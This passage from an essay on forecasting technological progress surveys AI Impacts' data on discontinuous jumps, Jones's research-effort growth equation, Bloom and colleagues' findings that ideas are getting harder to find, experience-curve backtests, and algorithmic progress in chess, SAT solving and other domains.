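Or progress may follow researchers' knowledge, which grows steadily because people learn at a fairly steady pace. This could keep progress smooth even in a field that has to clear one bottleneck at a time, as mathematics perhaps does. Greenblatt thought this explanation would be very difficult to test. He also allowed that steady progress might have some unknown cause that many fields share.

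Counting the discoveries behind most of the gain would help to choose between these explanations. If a few discoveries produced most of it and progress was still smooth, averaging over many small discoveries can't explain the smoothness. Steady growth in computing power, which MIT FutureTech's results point to, would then be an obvious candidate.

### Jumps in the historical record

The research group AI Impacts collected historical data on how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

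AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps in progress. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, then pursued the cases for which they could find data.

At each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and converted any excess into years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a measure stands at 600, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. They recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years large. Some trends were too irregular to extrapolate with confidence, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly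 broke with an established trend, and they called the jumps that did "robust".

The study found 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events.

| Event | Measure | Approximate jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | 400 |
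| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| Intercontinental missile | Speed of crossing | 500 |
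| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the choice of trend line. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if ships in general followed the same curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 looks like one of Yudkowsky's thresholds. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of an ocean liner, and aircraft got faster every few years after that. These gains didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until an aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required, and then the record reflected 16 years of them at once. The case also supports Christiano's reply, since anyone who followed the speed and range of aircraft could have seen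 the jump coming. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, makes the same point about intercontinental missiles.

Large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of total progress in the average trend, and 38% in trends with at least one such jump. So even in a collection that favours jumps, most progress came in other ways.

Jumps were most common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of ships. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoothest in the measures people try hardest to improve, but Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. The many-parts explanation has less support, because measures of basic physics, which one might expect to depend on fewer parts, were not especially prone to jumps.

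Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, around the time of the superconductor in the table, the rise in the record temperature went from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should also reconsider the rate of progress after it.

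Because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to jump, AI Impacts treats the results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Its earlier page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, calls the base rate of large jumps extremely low, but the group had verified only about five cases by then. With the larger collection, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

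The upper bound applies only to jumps as AI Impacts defined them. AI Impacts explains that its method subtracts the years since the last data point. A technology that made no progress for a century and then made a century's worth of expected progress in a day would therefore score zero, even though its progress was not steady.

Ten years is also a very high bar for machine learning. At a threefold gain a year, ten years of progress equals a 59,000-fold saving in compute. A discovery that cut compute tenfold would put the field only about two years ahead, far too little to count as a jump, but it could make a three-year forecast wrong by a factor of ten. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in either of its AI trends. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, which ends two years before the Stockfish engine's jump in 2020. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition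 contest over just three years.

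## The equation linking research effort to progress

Forecasters can use an equation from growth economics to predict how a change in the amount of research will affect the pace of progress. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) proposed the equation to explain why growth in rich countries had not sped up as they did more research.

### The terms of the equation

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation as

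$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of *A*, the efficiency of the technology. In machine learning, *A* is the accumulated gain in compute efficiency. *I* is research effort.

Lambda (*λ*) determines how much the growth rate responds to research effort at a given moment. If lambda is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling their number raises the growth rate by only 41%. If it is 0, extra researchers make no difference.

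Beta (*β*) determines how fast gains get harder. If beta is 0.55, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate from a given amount of effort by about a third. If beta is 0, gains never get harder, and if it is negative, each gain makes the next one easier. Theta (*θ*) converts effort into growth, and its value means little by itself because it depends on the units chosen for effort and efficiency.

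The random-search model with a power-law tail is a special case of this equation, where lambda is 1 and beta is the tail exponent *a*. Jones's version is more general because it allows for duplicated research and doesn't assume a particular reason why gains get harder.

Some earlier growth models, including Paul Romer's 1990 model, correspond to a beta of 0 and a lambda of 1. Growth is then proportional to the number of researchers, so a country that keeps adding researchers should grow faster and faster. Jones argued that the history of industrialised economies contradicts this. A positive beta removes the false prediction but makes long-run growth depend on how fast research effort grows, and ultimately on population growth, since the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever.

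The equation is usually written with constant exponents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI algorithms without assuming this. In the paper's fuller model, for example, a shortage of experiment compute could reduce the contribution of better AI systems to research. An exponent that correctly described past progress might then be wrong for future progress.

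### Growth in the long run

Suppose efficiency grows at a constant rate $g_A$ and effort at a constant rate $g_I$. The left-hand side of the equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. This requires the rise in $I^{\lambda}$ to cancel the fall in $A^{-\beta}$ exactly:

$$\lambda g_I = \beta g_A \quad\text{so}\quad g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_I = r\, g_I$$

In the long run, therefore, efficiency grows *r* times as fast as effort. If it grows faster than this, growth slows because gains get harder more quickly than new effort can compensate. Growth speeds up if efficiency is growing more slowly, since added effort then outpaces the rising difficulty.

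For example, suppose efficiency has long grown by 50% a year and effort by 25%. The growth rates in the equation are continuous, so the calculation uses natural logarithms:

$$r = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 1.25} = \frac{0.405}{0.223} \approx 1.8$$

Now suppose growth in research effort drops to 10% a year. Multiplying ln 1.1 by *r* gives 0.173, so efficiency will eventually grow by about 19% a year. A forecaster who extends the time trend will still predict 50% growth.

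The slowdown is gradual. When hiring slows, nobody has left the field and the next gain is no harder than it was the day before, so efficiency is still growing by 50% a year. Growth falls over the following years, as effort no longer rises fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Solving the equation shows how long this takes. If efficiency starts at $A_0$, its level after *T* years is

$$A_T = \left(A_0^{\beta} + \theta\beta \int_0^T I_s^{\lambda}\, ds\right)^{1/\beta}$$

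The integral raises the effort at each moment to the power lambda and sums the results over the period. The table applies this formula to the example. Every row that gives a lambda uses the same *r* of 1.8, with beta adjusted to match.

| Forecast | Growth rate after ten years | Total gain after five years | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trend | 50% | 7.6-fold | 58-fold |
| Lambda = 0.1 | 44% | 7.1-fold | 46-fold |
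| Lambda = 0.5 | 31% | 5.9-fold | 25-fold |
| Lambda = 1 | 25% | 5.0-fold | 17-fold |
| Long-run rate from the first day | 19% | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |

The long-run rate predicts the next five years poorly. With a lambda of 1, a forecaster who switched to 19% immediately would predict less than half the true gain. Growth eventually settles at a rate determined by *r*, and lambda determines how soon that happens. As lambda and beta shrink together, the effort-based forecast approaches the time trend, so with a very low lambda it is almost the same as a date-based forecast.

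A sudden expansion of research effort, unlike a change in its growth rate, does not alter the long-run growth rate of efficiency. Suppose the number of researchers doubles overnight and then goes back to growing by 25% a year. With a lambda of 1, efficiency growth jumps from 50% to 125% a year, then drifts back to 50%. Efficiency ends up about 3.5 times as high as it would have been without the doubling. In *Growth*, Jones (1998) makes a similar distinction between models in which a larger population raises long-run growth and models in which it raises only the level of income.

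### Four ways to estimate the exponents

The equation has three unknowns (theta, beta and lambda), so estimating them from data alone takes at least three growth rates, which require four measurements of efficiency. Because of random noise, more measurements are needed in practice. Erdil and colleagues survey four methods, which differ mainly in how much data they need and how much they assume.

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the average growth rate of efficiency by that of effort, as in the example. This ratio needs very little data and equals *r* exactly under steady growth. Erdil and colleagues show that it also works well when effort keeps rising and lambda is large, because recent effort then dominates the total.

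The ratio can be badly wrong after effort growth changes. In the example with a lambda of 1, a forecaster who measured both growth rates over the five years after the slowdown would estimate *r* at 3.4, nearly twice its true value, because progress would still be slowing down. Even a large economy may not satisfy the assumption of steady growth. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argues that rising education and research intensity had left the United States far from its long-run growth path. The error can also be large in software, where the ratio for one chess engine was about three times the estimate from a more careful method.

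Log-linear regression estimates beta and lambda separately. Taking logarithms of both sides of Jones's equation gives

$$\log g_A = \log\theta - \beta \log A + \lambda \log I$$

Standard regression software can fit this directly. The approximation requires frequent measurements, because effort should be roughly constant within each interval. Efficiency must also rise in every interval, since zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, for example, so Erdil and colleagues did not apply the regression to it. Longer intervals can avoid such falls, but effort then varies more within each one.

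Forecasters can account for luck by adding random shocks to the equation, then using maximum likelihood estimation to find the parameters that make the observed history most probable. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, progress fluctuates but doesn't jump. Software progress does sometimes jump, so Erdil and colleagues also use stable distributions, a wider family that can have heavy tails. Fitting a model without jumps to a history that contains them can bias the estimated exponents.

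The forecaster also has to decide whether to assume that each unit of effort has its own luck or that everyone working at the same time has good or bad luck together. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice substantially changes the estimates of lambda, beta and *r*, though there is little theoretical basis for making it. Maximum likelihood makes the best use of plentiful data when the model of luck is right, but they suggest regression may be better when the model is in serious doubt.

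Bayesian inference can work with very little data. The forecaster starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters, and updates it on the available measurements. Erdil and colleagues used broad priors, under which *r* had a 90% chance of lying between 0.027 and 37.5. Updating on a single measured rate of progress narrowed this range considerably in each of the four software fields they tried.

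Some of that precision may be misleading. With one measurement, nobody can check whether the equation fits the field. The result also depends on the prior in ways that are easy to miss. Erdil and colleagues had to choose a typical timescale for progress, and in their update, much slower progress tended to count partly as evidence of low returns. A forecaster who chooses a prior after looking at the data counts the same evidence twice.

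### Separating effort from the calendar

The main difficulty is that when research effort grows steadily, forecasters can't separate its effect from the effect of time. In the example, a model in which effort drives progress, with an *r* of 1.8, fits the past exactly as well as one in which efficiency grows by 50% a year regardless of effort. Neither better statistics nor more years of such data can show which model is right.

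Real effort never grows perfectly smoothly, so the data still hold some information for estimating beta and lambda separately. Erdil and colleagues gauge how much with a rule of thumb that multiplies the number of observations by $1-\rho^2$, where *ρ* is the correlation between the logs of efficiency and effort. In annual US data from 1948 to 2014, the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers was 0.974. This cuts 67 observations to the equivalent of about three, too few to rule out a lambda of zero.

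*r* can be estimated well despite a high correlation, as long as research effort drives progress. If it doesn't, *r* is just the ratio of two unrelated trends and can't predict how one will change when the other does. A precise estimate of *r* is therefore not evidence that effort drives progress.

Manufacturing has the same problem. Under Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright for his 1936 study of aircraft production, the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Progress depends on experience in the first law and on time in the second, but Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two become identical if cumulative production grows exponentially.

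The proof takes one substitution. Let cost *C* be proportional to $X^{-w}$, where *X* is cumulative production. If *X* grows as $e^{gt}$, then

$$C \propto (e^{gt})^{-w} = e^{-wgt}$$

This is Moore's law, with cost falling at the rate *wg*.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Sahal's result on 62 technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the exponents in Wright's law closely matched the predictions of Sahal's formula. In forecasts of later costs from earlier data, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law.

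For example, in the data that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues collected for *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), solar panel prices fell by about 11% a year while cumulative production grew by about 37%. In logs, these rates are 0.121 and 0.318, and their ratio is 0.38. Fitting Wright's law to the yearly changes also gives 0.38. Two steady trends with no causal connection would have produced much the same experience curve, even though the curve looks like evidence of learning.

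Lafond and colleagues extended Sahal's result to noisy data. Forecast errors come partly from future shocks and partly from uncertainty about the exponent. If experience has grown at a constant rate, both laws have the same expected error. If its growth has varied a lot, the exponent in Wright's law is easier to estimate, so forecasts based on that law improve, provided the law is true.

Cumulative production usually varies too little to help much, because adding up the years smooths out booms and slumps. In the data on magnesium, for example, the yearly growth rate of production varied three times as much as that of cumulative production. Research data have a similar weakness, since efficiency in Jones's equation depends on accumulated effort. One exceptional year of hiring barely changes the level of efficiency, and measurement errors can easily hide the change.

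Even a large change in effort may not settle the question, because progress can also affect effort. People move into fields that look promising, and lower prices lead customers to buy more. A clean test needs effort to change for reasons unrelated to the technology's prospects.

Manufacturing in the Second World War came close to being a natural experiment for separating the effects of experience and time on costs. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studied US military production, which followed the needs of the battlefield more than the price of weapons. Output rose quickly and then fell, so experience did not grow in step with time. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. Across three large data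 sets, the researchers attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a time trend.

This is some of the best evidence that effort has an effect of its own. It also suggests that a model based only on effort can miss much of the improvement, since about half would have happened anyway. But cumulative production is not the same as research effort, and the researchers could not tell whether costs fell because workers learned on the job or because companies did more research as they produced more. The effect of experience also varied widely between products, so the even split may not apply to any particular technology, let alone to software.

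### Problems with measuring effort and efficiency

Effort and efficiency were known in the examples so far, but in practice a forecaster has to decide who counts as working on a technology. Progress in chess engines could depend on the people who build the leading engines, or on everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrower count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base.

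If efficiency grows by 50% a year, a narrow count that grows by 40% a year gives an *r* of 1.2, and a broad count that grows by 10% gives 4.3. Both estimates lead to the same forecast as long as each count keeps growing at its old rate. But if the narrow group stops hiring while the broad field keeps growing, only the forecast based on the narrow count will show efficiency growth slowing. A forecaster who estimates *r* with the broad count and then multiplies it by the growth of the narrow one will predict efficiency growth of more than 300% a year.

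Advances from outside a field make it harder to decide which research to count. The price of light, for example, fell partly because of electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors wanted to use lighting in a study of research productivity, but gave up because they could not work out which research to count. Software has a similar problem, because larger computers let researchers run more experiments. If a model measures only the number of researchers, its estimate of their contribution will include gains that came partly from the computers.

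Measuring effort by spending captures both people and equipment, but when a field gets large, extra money can push up wages instead of buying more research. Dividing spending by wages partly corrects for this, although it still treats the newest recruit as equal to the average researcher. If a measure of effort changes for reasons unrelated to research, such as a new patent law, the estimated lambda will tend to be too low. The forecast then moves towards a simple time trend, whether or not effort matters.

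Forecasters also have to infer efficiency. Economists estimate an economy's productivity by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from its output, so the result depends on how they measure all three. According to one estimate that Erdil and colleagues cite, Chinese productivity grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004. Another data set, which assumes that China was already producing more in 1978, implies growth near zero. Any estimate of *r* for China would depend mostly on which series the forecaster used.

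In software, the forecaster has to summarise many gains in one number, although the size of a gain can vary with the scale of the system and the benchmark used. Researchers can choose one benchmark and track the resources needed to reach a set score, or make simplifying assumptions and fit a statistical model that averages over many systems. Erdil and colleagues consider neither approach fully satisfactory, but think both are better than no measure.

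Erdil and colleagues think the data often can't show which measure of research effort to use. One could try several counts of researchers and keep the one that best predicts progress, but in many fields no available measure clearly improves on a model that leaves effort out. The forecaster then has to rely on prior views about what drives progress. Running the forecast with several plausible measures at least shows how much it depends on the choice of measure.

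## Effort and predictability in chips, crops and other technologies

From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, while the research effort behind this trend grew about 18-fold. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treat chips as perhaps the best example of research becoming less productive. They also look for the same pattern in crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

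### How fast research productivity fell

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people researching it. If 100 researchers produce 4% growth a year, and 200 later produce the same 4%, research productivity has halved. The study tests the assumption, found in Romer's growth model and many others, that research productivity stays constant.

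The researchers usually measured effort by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with degrees. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, although some of it went on equipment. Spending is hard to break down by disease, so for cancer and heart disease they counted either all scientific publications or only those that reported clinical trials.

Output is measured differently in each field. For the whole economy, it is productivity growth, averaged over each decade. For crops, it is growth in yield per acre, smoothed to reduce the effect of weather. For drugs, it is the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year, and for diseases, it is the years of life saved by falling death rates.

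| Field | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 5.1% |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3% |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 3.4% |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.1% |
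| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 3.5% |
| Cancer, all types | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | 5.1% |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 10.1% |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 7.2% |

The crop figures in the table count only research on better seeds, and the disease figures count only clinical trials. Research productivity falls less when the counts are wider. If effort includes research on protecting crops from weeds and pests, the fall for corn is 12-fold instead of 52-fold, and cotton research becomes more productive over the period. If it includes all publications on cancer, the productivity of cancer research barely falls. In the published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) conclude that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere they looked, but cotton is an exception on the wider count.

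Research productivity also fell unevenly in some fields. Drug research was 11 times less productive in 2007 than in 1970, but only five times less productive by 2014. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s. In 1985, falling cancer mortality saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people for each published trial, but by 2006 it saved just over one. A forecaster who fitted a model to cancer research in 1985 would have expected productivity to keep rising.

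### What the chip trend cost

Bloom and colleagues assumed that chips improved at a constant rate of 35% a year (the continuous rate that doubles a quantity in two years) rather than measuring progress year by year, because the trend looks so straight on a graph. Under this assumption, research productivity falls by exactly the factor by which effort rises. Their finding is therefore that effort rose, with companies doing 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the same pace.

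Chips went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years, and each one took about 14% more research than the one before. Crop yields roughly doubled once between 1960 and 2015, while seed research rose between six-fold and 23-fold over 40 of those years. So further gains got harder much more slowly per doubling in chips than in crops. Research productivity still fell at similar annual rates in both, because chips went through many more doublings in the same time.

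Returns to research, *r*, are much higher for chips than for crops. Dividing the growth rate of transistor numbers by that of research effort gives an *r* of about 5 for chips. For crops, where yields grew by about 1.5% a year, *r* is between 0.2 and 0.3. Some of this gap comes from the choice of units. Halving the width of a transistor fits four times as many into the same area, so *r* for chips would be about 2.5 if progress were measured by the width of transistors instead of their number.

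Jones's equation gives a rough idea of what the extra research achieved. If lambda is 1 and chip research had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014, and by then would have been doubling only every eight years. The actual trend implies a rise of about three-million-fold. Nobody can check the 1,100-fold estimate, because chip research kept growing, and the record would look the same if progress had depended only on time and not on research effort.

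Research effort may also have followed the trend. As Bloom and colleagues note, many people treat the doubling of transistor density as a target for research. If companies spend whatever it takes to stay on schedule, research is still necessary, but the schedule determines how much of it they do. A forecaster could then predict transistor density very well by extending the trend line, until companies could no longer afford to keep to it.

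### Objections to the measures

The size of the fall in research productivity for chips depends on which research is counted. The study covers 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, many of which also did unrelated research. Different ways of excluding that research give falls between eight-fold and 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the growth of one company. Research productivity falls by every measure, but *r* ranges from about 2.5 to 7, which is a serious problem for forecasting.

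Another objection is that later recruits may be less able. Bloom and colleagues reply that their measure, research spending divided by graduate incomes, allows for this because less able researchers earn less and so add less to spending. This works only if pay reflects ability. The average graduate may also be less able than in the past because universities have expanded. Graduate incomes would then have risen more slowly than pay for a given level of ability, and dividing by them would overstate the growth in effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used national income per person instead of graduate incomes.

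They also assumed that researchers do not duplicate each other's work. Allowing for duplication would make the falls in research productivity smaller, but probably would not remove them. Halving the growth rate of effective research, which they call an extreme adjustment, would still leave research productivity in chips falling by more than 3% a year.

Discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, may have helped chip designers too, making chip research look more productive than it was. This can explain the fall in measured productivity only if such help was greater in the 1970s than later, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that it was. They are more concerned about missing research by early companies that have since disappeared, which would exaggerate the growth in effort, and they tried to include those companies.

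Research productivity fell 41-fold in the economy as a whole, and the studies of chips and individual crops show that it usually fell within a single product as well. The decline within products answers some economists' objection that the figures for the whole economy are misleading because the number of products has grown. If twice as many researchers work on twice as many products, each product gets the same attention as before and should improve at the same rate. The economy-wide decline answers a second objection, that old products run out of improvements while new ones keep the economy growing. If new products made up for the decline in old ones, research productivity would have held up in the economy as a whole.

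Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find if the number of researchers is compared with percentage growth, but asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. For chips, using the number of transistors added instead of percentage growth reverses the result. The number added to a chip each year rose about three-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher added about 165,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Crop yields only about doubled, so when effort is measured by seed research, the gain per researcher fell in bushels as well as in percentages.

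Bloom and colleagues concede part of this point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. That narrower question is the relevant one for algorithmic progress, which people also measure in proportional terms.

The fields in the study are also not a random sample. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, the researchers explain that they had to leave out many cases, including lighting. They also studied a broader sample of companies, with poorer data, and found that research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, by about 10% a year on average.

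### How well past trends predicted later costs

A backtest tests forecasts, which none of the evidence so far does, by fitting a model to data up to a past date and scoring it on what came next. Nagy and colleagues ran backtests on their 62 technologies, with records spanning 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas for predicting a product's cost. Moore's law uses the date, and Wright's law uses cumulative production. A third formula uses annual production, which should predict costs well if they fall because of economies of scale. The others are Wright's law with a one-year delay and two formulas that combine cumulative production with either annual production or the date.

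The formula that combined cumulative production with the date fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to separate effort from time by putting both into one equation. The other five formulas performed similarly to one another. Forecast errors depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the formula, and the best forecasts were for products such as beer, sugar and aluminium.

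Using Moore's law and data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range reflects the expected size of the error, so the true cost could easily fall outside it.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how likely forecast errors of each size are. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new, higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

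Let *K* be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, *τ* the number of years ahead, and *m* the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The expected squared error of the forecast, in logs, is then

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the mistake in the estimated drift, which adds to the forecast error every year. With five past changes, the typical error is 1.1*K* after one year and 5.5*K* after ten. With 33 past changes, the ten-year error falls to 3.6*K*. Even a much longer record can't reduce it below 3.2*K*, because nobody can foresee the shocks.

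Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The researchers corrected for this by allowing good and bad years to come in runs. However, they chose the strength of this effect to match the errors, and estimates from the individual technologies suggest it is much weaker. The good fit is therefore less convincing than it looks, and they say they could not establish whether the model is correctly specified.

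Some of their results support the long-slog model. Forecasts improved when they used more years of data, up to at least 16, which suggests that most technologies improve at a fairly constant rate. The researchers also found little evidence that the shocks had heavy tails. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, as we would expect if gains got harder to find, but few records were long enough to test this.

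Progress was not very steady from year to year, though, and the fastest-improving technologies also had the largest shocks. For a product whose cost fell by 10% a year on average, the standard deviation of the yearly change was typically about 10 percentage points. Under the averaging argument, a field would vary this much if it made only about two improvements a year and the standard deviation of their sizes equaled their average size. Research itself was probably steadier, because costs also rise and fall with the prices of materials. Over 25 years, the product's accumulated gains would still be about five times as large as the typical accumulated shock, assuming that good and bad years don't come in runs.

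Forecasts based on even a strong trend have wide error bands. By 2013, the price of solar panels had been falling by about 10% a year, with a *K* of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond's model gives a middle forecast for 2023 of 37% of the 2013 price, with a 95% range from 9% to 158%. The trend would probably continue, but the range includes prices higher than in 2013.

Lafond and colleagues applied the same approach to Wright's law, using 51 of the 53 technologies. Their backtest used actual production figures for the years being forecast, which real forecasters wouldn't have. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too.

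The extra information helped little in their forecast for solar panels. Wright's law gives a middle forecast of 30% of the original price after ten years, with a 95% range from 9% to 99%. Moore's law, fitted to the same data, gives the same middle forecast, with a range from 8% to 109%. Both ranges are narrower than the earlier one mainly because Lafond and colleagues assumed less tendency for good and bad years to come in runs. They cite an earlier study by Stephan Alberth that found experience curves vastly better than a time trend, but their own results are closer to those of Nagy and colleagues.

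Lafond and colleagues stress that the causal link between production and costs is not well established, which matters to a government that wants to make a technology cheaper by paying companies to produce more of it.

### Why some technologies improve faster

In these forecasts, the rate of improvement comes from each technology's own past. A theory based on effort should also explain why the rates differ so much. For example, the cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year and the cost of aluminium by about 2%.

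Chips have improved much faster than crops, and growth in research effort does not explain the difference. Research on corn and soybean seeds grew faster than research on chips, yet yields rose by only one or two per cent a year while transistor numbers rose by about 40% a year. To predict a new technology's progress from research effort, forecasters would need to know its returns to research, which they cannot infer from the growth of effort.

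The evidence on production is more mixed. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, cumulative production grew fastest for transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes, and their costs also fell fastest. The link is weaker outside electronics. Cumulative production grew faster for wind turbines than for solar panels, but the cost of turbines fell by only 4% a year, about a third as fast as the price of panels. Even the pattern in electronics could arise because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

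Patents are another measure of research activity. According to Lafond and colleagues, Magee and others found in 2016 that costs fell exponentially even in fields where the number of patents per year did not grow exponentially. The number of patents therefore does not seem to determine how fast costs fall. Patent data may still be informative, since Farmer and Lafond cite work by Benson and Magee that used it to help explain why some technologies improve faster than others.

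The structure of a technology may matter more than the amount of research. In the simplified model of designs with linked parts, *r* is one divided by the number of linked parts, so a design with many of them improves slowly however many people work on it. But *r* can't exceed 1 in that model, so it does not account for chips, whose *r* is well above 1 by every measure. Farmer and Lafond expect that theories will eventually explain the differences between technologies. Until then, a forecaster has to estimate the rate from the technology's own record, which is difficult in a new field with a short record.

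### The technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and tested 53. They dropped the other 13, including crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines and nuclear power, because these had not improved by a statistically significant amount. Nuclear power had become two or three times as expensive, and for several decades expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The price of coal has risen and fallen for 150 years without any long-term trend.

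Dropping these technologies makes sense in a study of how improving technologies behave, but it relies on hindsight, because the researchers judged each technology on its whole record, including years after many of the forecasts. Someone planning an early nuclear plant could not have known that nuclear power would fail the test. The error bands therefore describe technologies that went on to improve, which a forecaster can't identify in advance.

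Corn, also among the 13, showed no significant fall in price over 34 years, even though its yield per acre rose substantially. So whether a study finds steady progress in corn can depend on whether it measures yields or prices.

The original 66 were probably a favourable sample too. Most came from a database that researchers had compiled from usable figures in published work, and Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, which excludes a product that companies abandon after three years. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably have a strong sample bias, because they come from experience curves that others had chosen to publish. Even so, about one in five of the original 66 technologies showed no clear improvement, and the published error bands do not account for the risk of that happening.

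## Chess engines, solvers and textbook algorithms

Algorithms allow a cleaner test of the long-slog model than solar panels, whose cost depends on materials and factories as well as on research. In principle, anyone can run an old program and a new one on the same computer and compare their speed.

### Six kinds of algorithm

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered records of how quickly algorithms had improved. One domain includes SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Another includes mixed integer programming solvers, which look for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send out.

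| Domain | Measure | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | Time to solve practical and handcrafted contest problems, 2007–2011 | 19% less time each year |
| Chess and Go | Strength of the best programs | About 50 Elo rating points a year in chess, one stone a year in Go |
| Factoring | Length of the largest number factored | 5.5 digits a year |
| Physics simulation | Effective speed | Software gains about equal to hardware gains |
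| Operations research | Speed of mixed integer programming solvers | Doubling every year |
| Machine learning | Accuracy in speech, language and vision tasks | Steeply shrinking gains in percentage points |

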